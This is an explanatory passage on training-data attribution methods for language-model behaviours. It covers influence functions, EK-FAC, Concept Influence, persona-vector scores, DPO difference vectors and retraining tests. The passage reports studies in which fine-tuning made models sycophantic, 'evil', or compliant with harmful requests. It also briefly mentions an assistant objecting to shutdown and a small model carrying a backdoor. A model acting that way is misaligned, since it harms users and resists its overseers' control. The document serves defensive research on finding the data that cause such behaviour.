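Suppose the model has a single weight θ, the loss is ½(θ − z)², and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best θ is their mean, 3. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so that example's influence on θ is 3. The formula predicts that removing it would change θ by −0.75, but the mean of the other three is 2, so the true change is −1. The two differ because the formula is derived for a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing one example in four is a large change. With 1,000 examples and the same gradient, the predicted and true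 changes would both be about −0.003.

Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training examples. If moving the weights in some direction would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, one example can't move them far that way. Without this correction, every training image of a 7 seemed to help their classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap. The full formula showed that many of those 7s made recognition worse. For a similar classifier covering all ten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the results of removing examples one at a time and retraining.

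The meaning of a score's sign depends on the query and on the paper's convention. Koh and Liang use the test loss as q, so a positive influence means the example hurts performance. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign so that positive scores mark helpful examples. When the query is a reading along a sycophancy direction, the formula above gives positive scores to data that make the model more sycophantic.

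### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single minimum and that H has an inverse. Neither holds for large language models. Many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H can't be inverted. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature at the final weights may be negative in some directions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the original formula performs poorly in practice.

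*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) keeps the method but changes what it estimates. The new calculation starts from the weights the model actually has. It asks how they would move to lower the loss on z if there were a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for changing the weights. The answer is the proximal Bregman response function, and for a small ε it moves the weights by

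dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights. Its curvature is never negative, and the damping term λ adds a little in every direction, so the inverse always exists. Kowal and colleagues write their formulas with H but use an approximation of this kind, and H stands for such an approximation in the rest of this section.

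In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used this version on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They warn that it describes only small changes around the finished model and probably misses large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as an exact answer to a different question, rather than an approximate answer to the original one. The score therefore estimates how a little more of the example would change the finished model.

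Wei and colleagues reach a similar formula by asking how the model would respond to further training, without assuming it is at a minimum. Their formula has an extra term for how further training would move the model anyway, because it has not finished learning. Other work usually omits this term on the grounds that it is small near a minimum.

### EK-FAC

Calculating G exactly is impossible for a large model. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated G with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

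The approximation uses the fact that, for one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. The method first treats different weight matrices as independent, so each has its own curvature. It then approximates that curvature using two much smaller matrices, one recording how the entries of the inputs vary together and the other how those of the output gradients do. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these two matrices have 33.6 million entries in total.

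This is the older K-FAC method, which assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced a correction. The two small matrices define a new set of axes for the weights. EK-FAC keeps these axes but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, which costs another 16.8 million numbers. Applying the inverse then takes three steps:

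1. Express the query's gradient in the new axes.
2. Divide each entry by the curvature along its axis plus λ.
3. Convert the result back to the original weights.

For example, suppose there are two axes with curvatures of 3.9 and 0.1, the damping λ is 0.1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (−2, 0) and another has (0, −1). Without any correction, their influences are 2 and 1. Dividing by the curvature plus λ, which is 4 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second, changes them to 0.5 and 5. The second example now ranks first because the rest of the training data constrains movement along the second axis much less than along the first. Without damping, the second example's score would be 10, and a curvature of zero would make the score infinite.

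Researchers fit this approximation once per model. For each query, they apply the inverse to the query's gradient, then take the dot product of the result with every training example's gradient. Most of the remaining compute goes into calculating the training gradients, which for a whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training itself. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to reduce the corpus to 10,000 candidates per query, but they note that this misses influential text that shares few words with the query. Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough to score in full.

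### Concept Influence

The influence formula works for any query that has a gradient. Concept Influence uses the reading along a direction v at layer ℓ:

q(θ) = v · a_ℓ(x_test)

Here a_ℓ(x_test) is the model's activation at that layer for a test input. The influence of a training example is then

−∇(v · a_ℓ(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The only change from an ordinary influence function is the first gradient, which measures how the weights would have to change to raise the reading on the same test text.

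Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own answers to the questions that test for a trait as test inputs. A judge model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, and they average the query gradients over the highest-rated answers (the top five in their main experiments). They place the persona vectors at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and fit EK-FAC on 5,000 training examples with λ = 0.001.

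Kowal and colleagues compute training gradients only for the self-attention weights, which control how a layer copies information between tokens. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP weights, which process each token separately. Kowal and colleagues report that self-attention gave similar results with much less memory. When they used only one layer in every five or six, the scores still had a correlation above 0.9 with the full calculation in almost all settings, but only 0.6–0.7 for medical advice and mathematics.

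Changing the query may help less in larger models. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training data behind an answer in which an assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In a 52-billion-parameter model, they were much closer in meaning, although a keyword search had chosen the candidates. Word matching may therefore be a smaller problem for ordinary influence functions in larger models than in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Kowal and colleagues studied.

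### Weights above the direction's layer

A reading at layer 16 can't depend on the weights in layer 17, because the model computes the reading before it uses those weights. The query's gradient is therefore zero for every weight above v's layer. EK-FAC treats weight matrices as independent, so the influence is a sum of separate contributions from each matrix, and the matrices above v's layer contribute nothing. With an exact Hessian they could still contribute, because retraining might adjust earlier layers in response to changes in later ones.

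The score doesn't measure how a training example would change the later weights. Their current values still affect the score, because the training loss gradient passes back through them to reach the earlier layers. Suppose a model already represents flattery at layer 16, and a training example teaches the later layers to turn that representation into more extravagant praise. The model becomes more sycophantic, but the reading at layer 16 stays the same, so Concept Influence gives the example a score of zero, whereas an ordinary influence function could detect its effect.

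Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a query at layer 16 ignores the training updates to about half of them and may miss a large part of what fine-tuning does. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on the test loss was spread roughly evenly across layers in their pretrained models. The upper and lower layers picked out training text with wording closer to the query's, while the middle layers picked out more abstract similarities. Concept Influence might therefore rely less on shared wording partly because it leaves out the upper layers, whatever the direction represents. An ordinary influence function limited to the same layers would be a useful control.

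### From Concept Influence to a dot product

To see how the cheaper scores follow, it helps to separate the activations from the weights. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at v's layer. Let J_train be the matrix that records how each weight affects that activation for the training input, and J_test the same for the test input. Concept Influence is then

−vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ g

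Reading from right to left, g describes how the training example would change its own activation, J_trainᵀ turns this into a change in the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for curvature. J_test then gives the resulting change in the test activation, and v measures that change along the direction. Kowal and colleagues arrive at the score that takes the least compute in four steps.

| Step | Resulting score | Information discarded |
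|---|---|---|
| Set H to the identity | −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g | How much the other training data resist the change |
| Set J_test J_trainᵀ to the identity | −v · g | Whether the change carries over to the test input |
| Replace −g with a difference between activations | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | The actual direction and size of the training update |
| Drop the model's own response | v · a(x, y) | What the model would already have written |

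In the last two rows, x is the training prompt, y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response to x.

The first step gives the dot product of two weight gradients, which is the effect of one small step of gradient descent on the example from the finished model. *Steering by Influence* argues that the curvature correction favours examples that specifically affect the concept over those that disturb the model broadly. Without the correction, an unusual training example with a large gradient can score highly for many unrelated concepts.

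The second step, which removes the Jacobians, is more drastic. The test input appears in the formula only through J_test, so this step removes it too and leaves the direction as the whole query. Only the first step, which drops the second-order information in the Hessian, fits Kowal and colleagues' description of the faster scores as first-order approximations to Concept Influence. Nothing in the theory suggests that J_test J_trainᵀ, which the second step drops, should be close to the identity.

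### A case where the ranking reverses

A single linear layer shows what the second step can change. Its activation is a = Wx, where W is the weight matrix and x the input. The gradient of the reading v · a with respect to W is the matrix v x_testᵀ, and the gradient of the training loss is g x_trainᵀ. Multiplying these matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives

(v · g)(x_test · x_train)

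The first factor measures whether the training example pushes its own activation along v. The second measures how much the two inputs overlap, which determines how much of the change carries over from one to the other. Gradient descent subtracts the training gradient, so the predicted rise in the reading is minus this product times the step size.

Let v = (1, 0) and x_test = (1, 1), and compare two training examples:

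| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Training input x | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Loss gradient g | (−0.5, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| v · g | −0.5 | −2 |
| Overlap with the test input | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted rise per unit step | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score without the overlap, −v · g | 0.5 | 2 |

The full product ranks A first, and the score without the overlap ranks B first by a factor of four. Applying the updates confirms the full product's ranking. A step of size 1 on example A adds 0.5 to both entries in the top row of W, which raises the test reading by 1.0. The same step on B adds 2 to the first entry and subtracts 2 from the second. These changes cancel on the test input, so the reading stays the same.

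B still has a large effect on its own input, (1, −1), where it raises the reading by 4. If A is a flattering reply about a poem and B is a flattering comment in a code review, B might make the model much more sycophantic about code without affecting how it discusses poems. A score that ignores the overlap would be wrong about the poems, but it might find data that matter in situations the test inputs left out. The more useful score depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the behaviour on particular prompts or screen a dataset for anything that might cause it.

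In this layer, J_test J_trainᵀ equals the overlap times the identity matrix, so the second step would be harmless if every training input overlapped equally with the test input. Equal overlap is more plausible for a dataset made entirely of short conversations than for one that mixes conversations with code. In a deep network, the matrix can also mix directions, so a training example that moves its own activation along one direction may move the test activation along another.

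The curvature correction would change the scores again. If many other training examples had inputs like (1, 1), changing the response to that input would also change the responses to theirs. If these examples raised the curvature along A's gradient from 1 to 4, A's predicted rise would fall from 1.0 to 0.25, ignoring damping.

### Projection difference

The third step replaces a gradient with a comparison between two texts. Researchers have the model write its own response y′ to the training prompt, run the model on both responses, and subtract one mean activation from the other:

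projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Chen and colleagues proposed this score along with persona vectors. A positive value means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

The loss gradient g points in the direction that makes the training response less probable, and gradient descent moves the activation the opposite way, so the projection difference corresponds to −v · g. Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign when they define Concept Influence and then write v · g as proportional to the projection difference, which leaves the reversal implicit. Ranking data from high to low by v · g as written would put the data that reduce the trait at the top.

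The substitution would be exact if training minimised the squared error ½‖a − a(x, y)‖², where a is the model's activation. The negative gradient at a = a(x, y′) would then be a(x, y) − a(x, y′), which is the difference in the formula. A language model's actual loss depends on next-token probabilities, so its gradient needn't point along this difference. If the training response is in French and the model's own response is in English, the difference also includes everything that distinguishes the two languages. Projecting onto v removes most of the language component only if v is nearly orthogonal to it.

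The score also depends on which response y′ the model generates. Suppose the model flatters users half the time when they share a poem, and the training response is flattering. The projection difference is then close to zero if y′ is also flattering, but large if y′ is honest. Averaging over several responses would reduce this noise but take longer.

The method has the advantage of needing only the model before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a way to screen data before training, which can catch examples that filters based on language models miss. Concept Influence, as Kowal and colleagues use it, takes its test answers and gradients from the fine-tuned model, so the unwanted training has already happened. But a score from the original model can't reflect changes from fine-tuning.

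### Vector filter

Dropping the model's own response leaves the vector filter, the reading of the training response alone:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

This equals the projection difference plus the reading of the response that the model would have given anyway. If that reading were the same for every prompt, the two scores would rank the data identically. In practice, some prompts invite a trait much more than others:

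| Training example | Reading of the training response | Reading of the model's own response | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a birthday poem | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Praise for a reckless investment | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The vector filter ranks the poem first, although the model would have praised it almost as warmly without the training. The projection difference ranks the investment first because the training response there differs from what the model would have generated. Kowal and colleagues expect the filter's main weakness to be that it can select examples that resemble the model's existing behaviour, from which the model has little to learn.

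The two low-compute scores preserve some of Concept Influence's ranking. Across Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, the three scores that use a direction generally agreed more with one another than the two low-compute scores did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence also correlated moderately with ordinary influence functions, between 0.37 and 0.45 except on medical advice. Using a direction as the query evidently changes the ranking a good deal, even when the rest of the calculation stays the same.

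### Difference vectors for preference data

DPO data come in pairs, so there is already a second response to subtract. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compare the accepted response r⁺ with the rejected response r⁻:

datapoint vector = a(x, r⁺) − a(x, r⁻)

Each activation is an average over the tokens of the response. The vector describes the direction in which DPO should push the model during training on the pair. Computing it doesn't require the model to generate a response, because the rejected response takes the place of the model's own.

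That substitution suits DPO because the model and its frozen copy are identical at the start of training, so every pair has the same weight in the loss, even if the model already prefers the accepted response. As training continues, pairs the model has learned get less weight, and the datapoint vector doesn't account for this.

Xiao and Aranguri build the query in the same way. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After DPO, it sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For a prompt p where the model before DPO gives response r₀ and the model after DPO gives r₁, they define

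behaviour change vector = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

The score is the cosine similarity between the behaviour change vector and the datapoint vector. It is positive if the datapoint pushes the model towards the new behaviour and negative if it pushes the model away.

They generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses from each model, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful responses only after DPO and only with the instruction. They then averaged the 150 behaviour change vectors at layer 20, one of the two layers where steering worked best. Adding twice this average to the activations of the model before DPO raised its rate of harmful responses from 0 to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one. The direction therefore seems to represent giving harmful responses when a formatting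 instruction is present, rather than a general willingness to cause harm.

All the activations come from the pre-DPO model, even for responses that the post-DPO model wrote. Xiao and Aranguri also tried taking each response's activations from the model that wrote it. The resulting vectors were similar to the original ones, with cosine similarities of 0.89–0.96 across layers, but steering with them produced harmful responses only 19% of the time. This may be because subtracting activations from two different models also captures other changes from DPO.

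Unlike the dot product in the earlier scores, cosine similarity ignores the size of the difference between the two responses. If the behaviour change vector is (1, 0), a pair with the datapoint vector (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while a pair with (0.1, 0) has a dot product of 0.1 and a cosine of 1. The cosine favours pairs whose responses differ in the target behaviour and little else, and prevents long or unusual responses from dominating the ranking. But it can also put a pair at the top when its two responses are almost the same.

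### Computing time

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples from their dataset of malicious opinions:

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | 20.4 times as fast |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 8.2 times as fast |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | about the same |
| Influence functions | 1,161 s | 1 |

The times for the last two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Replacing the test loss with a direction adds almost no time, because nearly all the time goes into the training gradients. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model has to generate its own responses. At these rates, scoring 100,000 examples would take about an hour and a half with the vector filter and more than 32 hours with Concept Influence.

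Part of the 20-fold gap may come from the implementation, and better engineering might narrow it. Calculating gradients usually takes only a few times as long as running the model forwards. Kowal and colleagues processed one example at a time for the gradient methods, and handling a separate set of gradients for each example is slow.

Xiao and Aranguri report a similar saving on preference data. Ranking all 378,341 pairs with their direction took 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS, a method that compares compressed gradients from a low-rank adapter, took 128 hours and cost $320. Having a language model rate the toxicity of every response cost $500. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 prompts, which their direction and LESS needed but the toxicity ratings did not.

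Scores based on activations also make it easier to test many directions. The mean activation of a training response doesn't depend on the query, so researchers can store it once and score the response against any new direction at the same layer with a dot product. For 100,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the stored activations take up less than a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Full gradients are far too large to store. Grosse and colleagues instead compress the gradients of hundreds of queries, keep those in memory, and compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. They therefore calculate each training gradient only once for all the queries, but testing another direction later requires calculating those gradients again.

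## Retraining tests: whether the ranked data cause the behaviour

Attribution scores predict how a model would behave if its training data had been different. A retraining test checks that prediction. Researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model from the same starting point, and measure the behaviour. If the behaviour weakens more than it does when they remove the same number of random examples, the ranked examples helped to cause it. Reading the top-ranked examples can't show this, because a reply can look sycophantic without having contributed to the model's sycophancy.

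### What a retraining test measures

Removing the top-ranked examples before retraining tests whether the behaviour depends on them, while training on only those examples tests whether they are enough to produce it. The results can differ if the data are redundant. Suppose 1,000 examples contribute to flattery and any 200 of them would be enough to produce it. If researchers remove the 500 highest-ranked examples, the model still learns to flatter from the other 500, so the ranking appears to have failed, even though training on the removed 500 alone would also produce flattery.

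Other effects can make a ranking look better than it is. Removing a fifth of the data usually means a fifth fewer training steps, so the model may learn less of everything, including the trait. Two training runs on identical data can also differ because of their random seeds. A good test therefore includes random removals, repeated runs and a measure of general ability. It also uses test prompts that were not used to build the query.

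Even a successful test confirms the ranking only for a group of examples, not for each example in it. If removing 3,000 examples halves a behaviour, 2,000 of them may have been irrelevant.

### Predicting a shift before training

Chen and colleagues measured how training data projected onto a persona vector and how much the corresponding trait changed after fine-tuning. Xiao and Aranguri describe the correlations between the two as strong. Each trained model is one data point in this comparison, so the result supports using projections to decide whether a whole dataset is safe to train on.

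A reading is weaker evidence of which examples within a dataset are responsible for the behaviour. Every response in a dataset of malicious opinions might have a high reading for evil because of its hostile tone, even if the model learned its malice from only a tenth of them. Identifying that tenth requires changing the dataset according to the ranking and retraining the model.

### Four half-bad datasets

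Kowal and colleagues ran retraining tests on four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained conspiracy-minded opinions, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and ranked the examples with ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. They then retrained without the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and a judge model scored the new models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

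For evil in Qwen, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model much more evil than training on the whole mixture. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while a selected subset produced a score about ten times as high. A small part of a dataset can therefore have a strong effect that the rest mostly hides.

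Concept Influence gave the best results for evil in Qwen on all four datasets, but projection difference was best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting what the model would have written anyway helped because Qwen already scored about 5 for sycophancy before fine-tuning. In Llama, the direction-based scores generally beat ordinary influence functions on both traits, and even the vector filter did well. The insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was nothing to attribute to that dataset. Using a direction as the query helped more consistently than any particular way of scoring data against it.

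All of these queries were persona vectors. Kowal and colleagues present Concept Influence as a method for SAE features too, but in these experiments they used SAEs only to group the training data. They also tried crosscoder features as queries on a small model with a backdoor, but there they measured how well the scores retrieved the backdoor examples, without retraining. Their retraining results are therefore evidence about difference-of-means vectors and should not be extended to SAE or crosscoder features without a further test.

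Using a dataset that is half bad examples also makes the task easier than it might be in practice. A method that ranks every bad example above every good one will do well, even if it can't tell which bad examples matter most. Kowal and colleagues recognise that some bad examples cause more misalignment than others, but removing data from this mixture mostly tests whether a method can find the bad half.

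### Where the low-compute scores fail

For evil behaviour in Qwen, the vector filter and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. Both methods did much worse on the maths data, where the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples.

One of the bad maths examples shows why this might happen. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144, when the answer is 72. Nothing in that text is malicious, so its activations are unlikely to line up with an evil direction. Training on many such mistakes can still make the model give more evil answers to unrelated questions. Gradient methods are more likely to detect this because they estimate what training on the example would do, whatever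 the example appears to be about.

The evidence on projection difference is more mixed. Kowal and colleagues found it less reliable than influence functions on data far from the test questions, but they also cite the maths data as a case where it can work when the vector filter fails. For sycophancy in Qwen, it beat influence functions on all four datasets, including maths. A wrong solution and the model's own solution share the same prompt, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what maths problems have in common, which may leave a clearer signal from the mistake.

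The three direction-based scores tended to correlate with one another, but their success on the maths data varied widely. Correlation between them therefore does not guarantee that any of them identifies the data that caused the behaviour.

### Filtering a real chat dataset

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees. About 2–3% of it is toxic. They ranked the English part by its estimated contribution to evil, kept different amounts of the safest data, and fine-tuned a model on each selection. They call the model Qwen2-7B-Base in the text and in the heading of the results figure, but Qwen2.5-7B in the caption. Qwen2 is more likely to be right, because they explain that Qwen2.5 already followed instructions too well before fine-tuning for the experiment to be informative.

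| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| Full dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter avoided most of the increase in the evil score without reducing the model's instruction-following ability, and it had the best results overall. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it did better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data.

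The table makes the filter look somewhat better than it is. Evil scores rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on any 5% of the data would probably have scored below 2.3. Comparing the filter with other selections of the same size is more informative. The absolute differences are also small, at 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The vector filter failed on maths but did best here. Toxic conversations usually contain visibly toxic text, which the filter can detect from the response's own activations. Its success on chat data is therefore little reason to trust it on data whose effect isn't visible in the text.

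### Removing and swapping preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted, whereas the researchers in the experiments on half-bad data had added the bad examples themselves. During DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, OLMo 2 7B developed a tendency to comply with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction. To build the pairs, the model's developers collected responses from 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them. For each prompt, they used the best-graded response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

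In one of the five pairs that best matched Xiao and Aranguri's direction, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response provides the poem and the rejected one refuses. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, so DPO was teaching the model to prefer compliance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refuses. Some of those refusals are excessive, such as one that declines to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

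To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and reran DPO in full each time. In other runs they kept the pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses. They built the direction from prompts written by another model, but tested the retrained models on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini judged whether the responses were harmful and agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

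They compared their direction with LESS, the gradient method, and with a language model that rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair. With the data unchanged, 7.63% of responses were harmful. The table gives the percentage after each change.

| Change to the data | Random pairs | LESS | Direction | Toxicity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
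| Remove 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| Swap 30,000 | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest along the direction cut the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%, each the best result for its type of change. But at the smallest removal, the direction came third. Removing only 3,000 pairs by toxicity rating cut the rate by 54%, so the ratings would have been better for a developer who wanted to discard as little data as possible. The direction's clearest advantage over both alternatives is its much lower cost.

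### How much of the drop comes from the ranking

The random removals show roughly how much the results vary by chance. Their harmful rates ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, a spread of about 1.5 points. The published margins of error are only about half a point either way, but they come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out differences between training runs.

By that standard, the direction clearly found pairs that contribute to the behaviour. Removing 30,000 of them left a harmful rate 3.8 points lower than removing 30,000 random pairs. At that size, the direction beat the toxicity ratings by only 0.75 points, which could easily be noise. The ratings' 1.65-point lead at the smallest size may also be noise. The tests give stronger evidence that all three rankings are informative than that any one is best.

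LESS did worse at 30,000 removals than at 12,000. The harmful rate rose from about 3.1% to 5.78%, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity becomes noisy for pairs that are less like the query. The rise suggests that the extra 18,000 pairs included some that were teaching the model to refuse, because removing only irrelevant pairs should have left the rate near 3.1%.

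The ranking explains only part of the 78% reduction from swapping, because swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the harmful rate by 35%. Reversing 8% of the preferences at random probably weakens DPO in general. After the random swap, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 68.5%, and it refused more safe requests. Choosing the swapped pairs by the direction instead of at random lowered the harmful rate by a further 3.3 points, and the equivalent figure for removal was 3.8 points. Swapping therefore looks better overall, but it benefits no more from the ranking than removal does.

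The smaller swaps are also hard to reconcile with the theory behind attribution scores. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair exactly reverses its gradient, so a first-order estimate, which adds up the scores of individual pairs, predicts that swapping will have twice the effect of removal. But the harmful rate was 6.33% after swapping the direction's top 12,000 pairs, compared with 3.30% after removing them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that correctly labelled pairs have an effect only once there are enough of them.

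Removal did no measurable harm to maths or instruction-following. Removing 30,000 pairs selected using the direction left the GSM8K score practically unchanged at 72.9%. Swapping the same pairs lowered it to 68.2%, about as much as swapping random pairs did.

### Removing whole sources

Xiao and Aranguri also used the rankings to look for bad source models. They calculated what share of each model's accepted responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from the four models with the highest shares. When they ranked the pairs with their direction, this lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%. Scoring each pair by its closest match among the 150 separate behaviour vectors, instead of by the vectors' average, lowered it to 1.17%, about 85% below the original rate.

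This was the largest reduction in the study, but the variant also removed far more data. The four models it selected had written over 92,000 of the accepted responses, about a quarter of the dataset. Those selected with the toxicity ratings had written about 32,000, so the methods weren't compared on equal amounts of data. The results also don't include a control that removes four models at random. Removing whole sources may be a practical way to clean a preference dataset, and the maths score didn't fall, but the result is little evidence of which pairs were responsible.

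Results with the variant also show that the order of the methods is unstable. When Xiao and Aranguri used it to remove 30,000 individual pairs, the harmful rate was 4.52%, compared with 2.86% for the averaged direction. They studied only one behaviour this way, because each test needs a full DPO run and few developers release the data and checkpoints needed to run such tests elsewhere.

### Detecting bad data and finding influential data

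If all the training data are bad, a method can't succeed by separating good from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used three such datasets, each with 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B and other models on these datasets and measured emergent misalignment with 44 questions on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

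Their attribution methods used gradients without any direction. They built the query from the fine-tuned model's answers to the 44 questions, giving misaligned and aligned answers weights of opposite sign. This reduces the problem of using a single test example, because features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancel. They ranked the data with EK-FAC influence functions and with the simpler cosine similarity between gradients. As a baseline they used WildGuard, an open classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. They trained 12 models for each filter, with different starting values and data orders, so their results depend less on chance than those from single runs.

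After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the data.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | about 45% |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

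The influence scores separated examples that WildGuard barely distinguished. The difference was larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections. One choice of 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave 20%. They also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment tended to fall from the most influential tenth to the least, so the scores were informative throughout the ranking.

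Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples still became misaligned, although they also learned less of the bad career advice itself, giving bad answers in that domain slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. The scores may therefore partly measure how effectively an example teaches bad advice, rather than anything that specifically makes that advice generalise to other subjects.

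Paulo and colleagues then mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the data selected by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth selected by WildGuard, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad examples. EK-FAC's advantage was much clearer in the datasets that contained only bad advice.

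A small example shows how the worse detector can be the better filter. Suppose that four bad examples raise the misalignment rate by 5, 1, 1 and 1 points, and four good examples have no effect. The effects simply add up. Two methods rank them as follows:

| | Effects in ranked order | AUROC | Fall after removing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1, 1, 1, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2 points |
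| Influence estimate | 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 5 points |

AUROC compares each bad example with each good one, so the order of the bad examples among themselves doesn't affect it. The detector gets all 16 comparisons right but ranks the most damaging example fourth. The influence estimate ranks the most damaging example first but gets three comparisons wrong, because it ranks one good example above three bad ones.

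The same distinction applies to scores that use a direction. The vector filter is a detector, Concept Influence is meant to estimate influence, and projection difference falls in between. A high AUROC on labelled data doesn't replace a retraining test for any of them. Paulo and colleagues didn't include a direction in their comparison, and half the examples in each of Kowal and colleagues' synthetic datasets were good, so neither study shows how well a direction would rank examples that are all bad.

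WildGuard may also be a weaker baseline than the best possible detector. It labelled all the bad advice as harmful, so Paulo and colleagues ranked examples by its confidence, which nobody had calibrated for this purpose. They also had a language model rate properties of the advice, including its wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

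The examples hint that absurd advice may have more influence than advice that is merely poor. One of the most influential examples is advice to explain a gap in employment by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for why some bad advice matters more than other bad advice.

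### Different models learn from different examples

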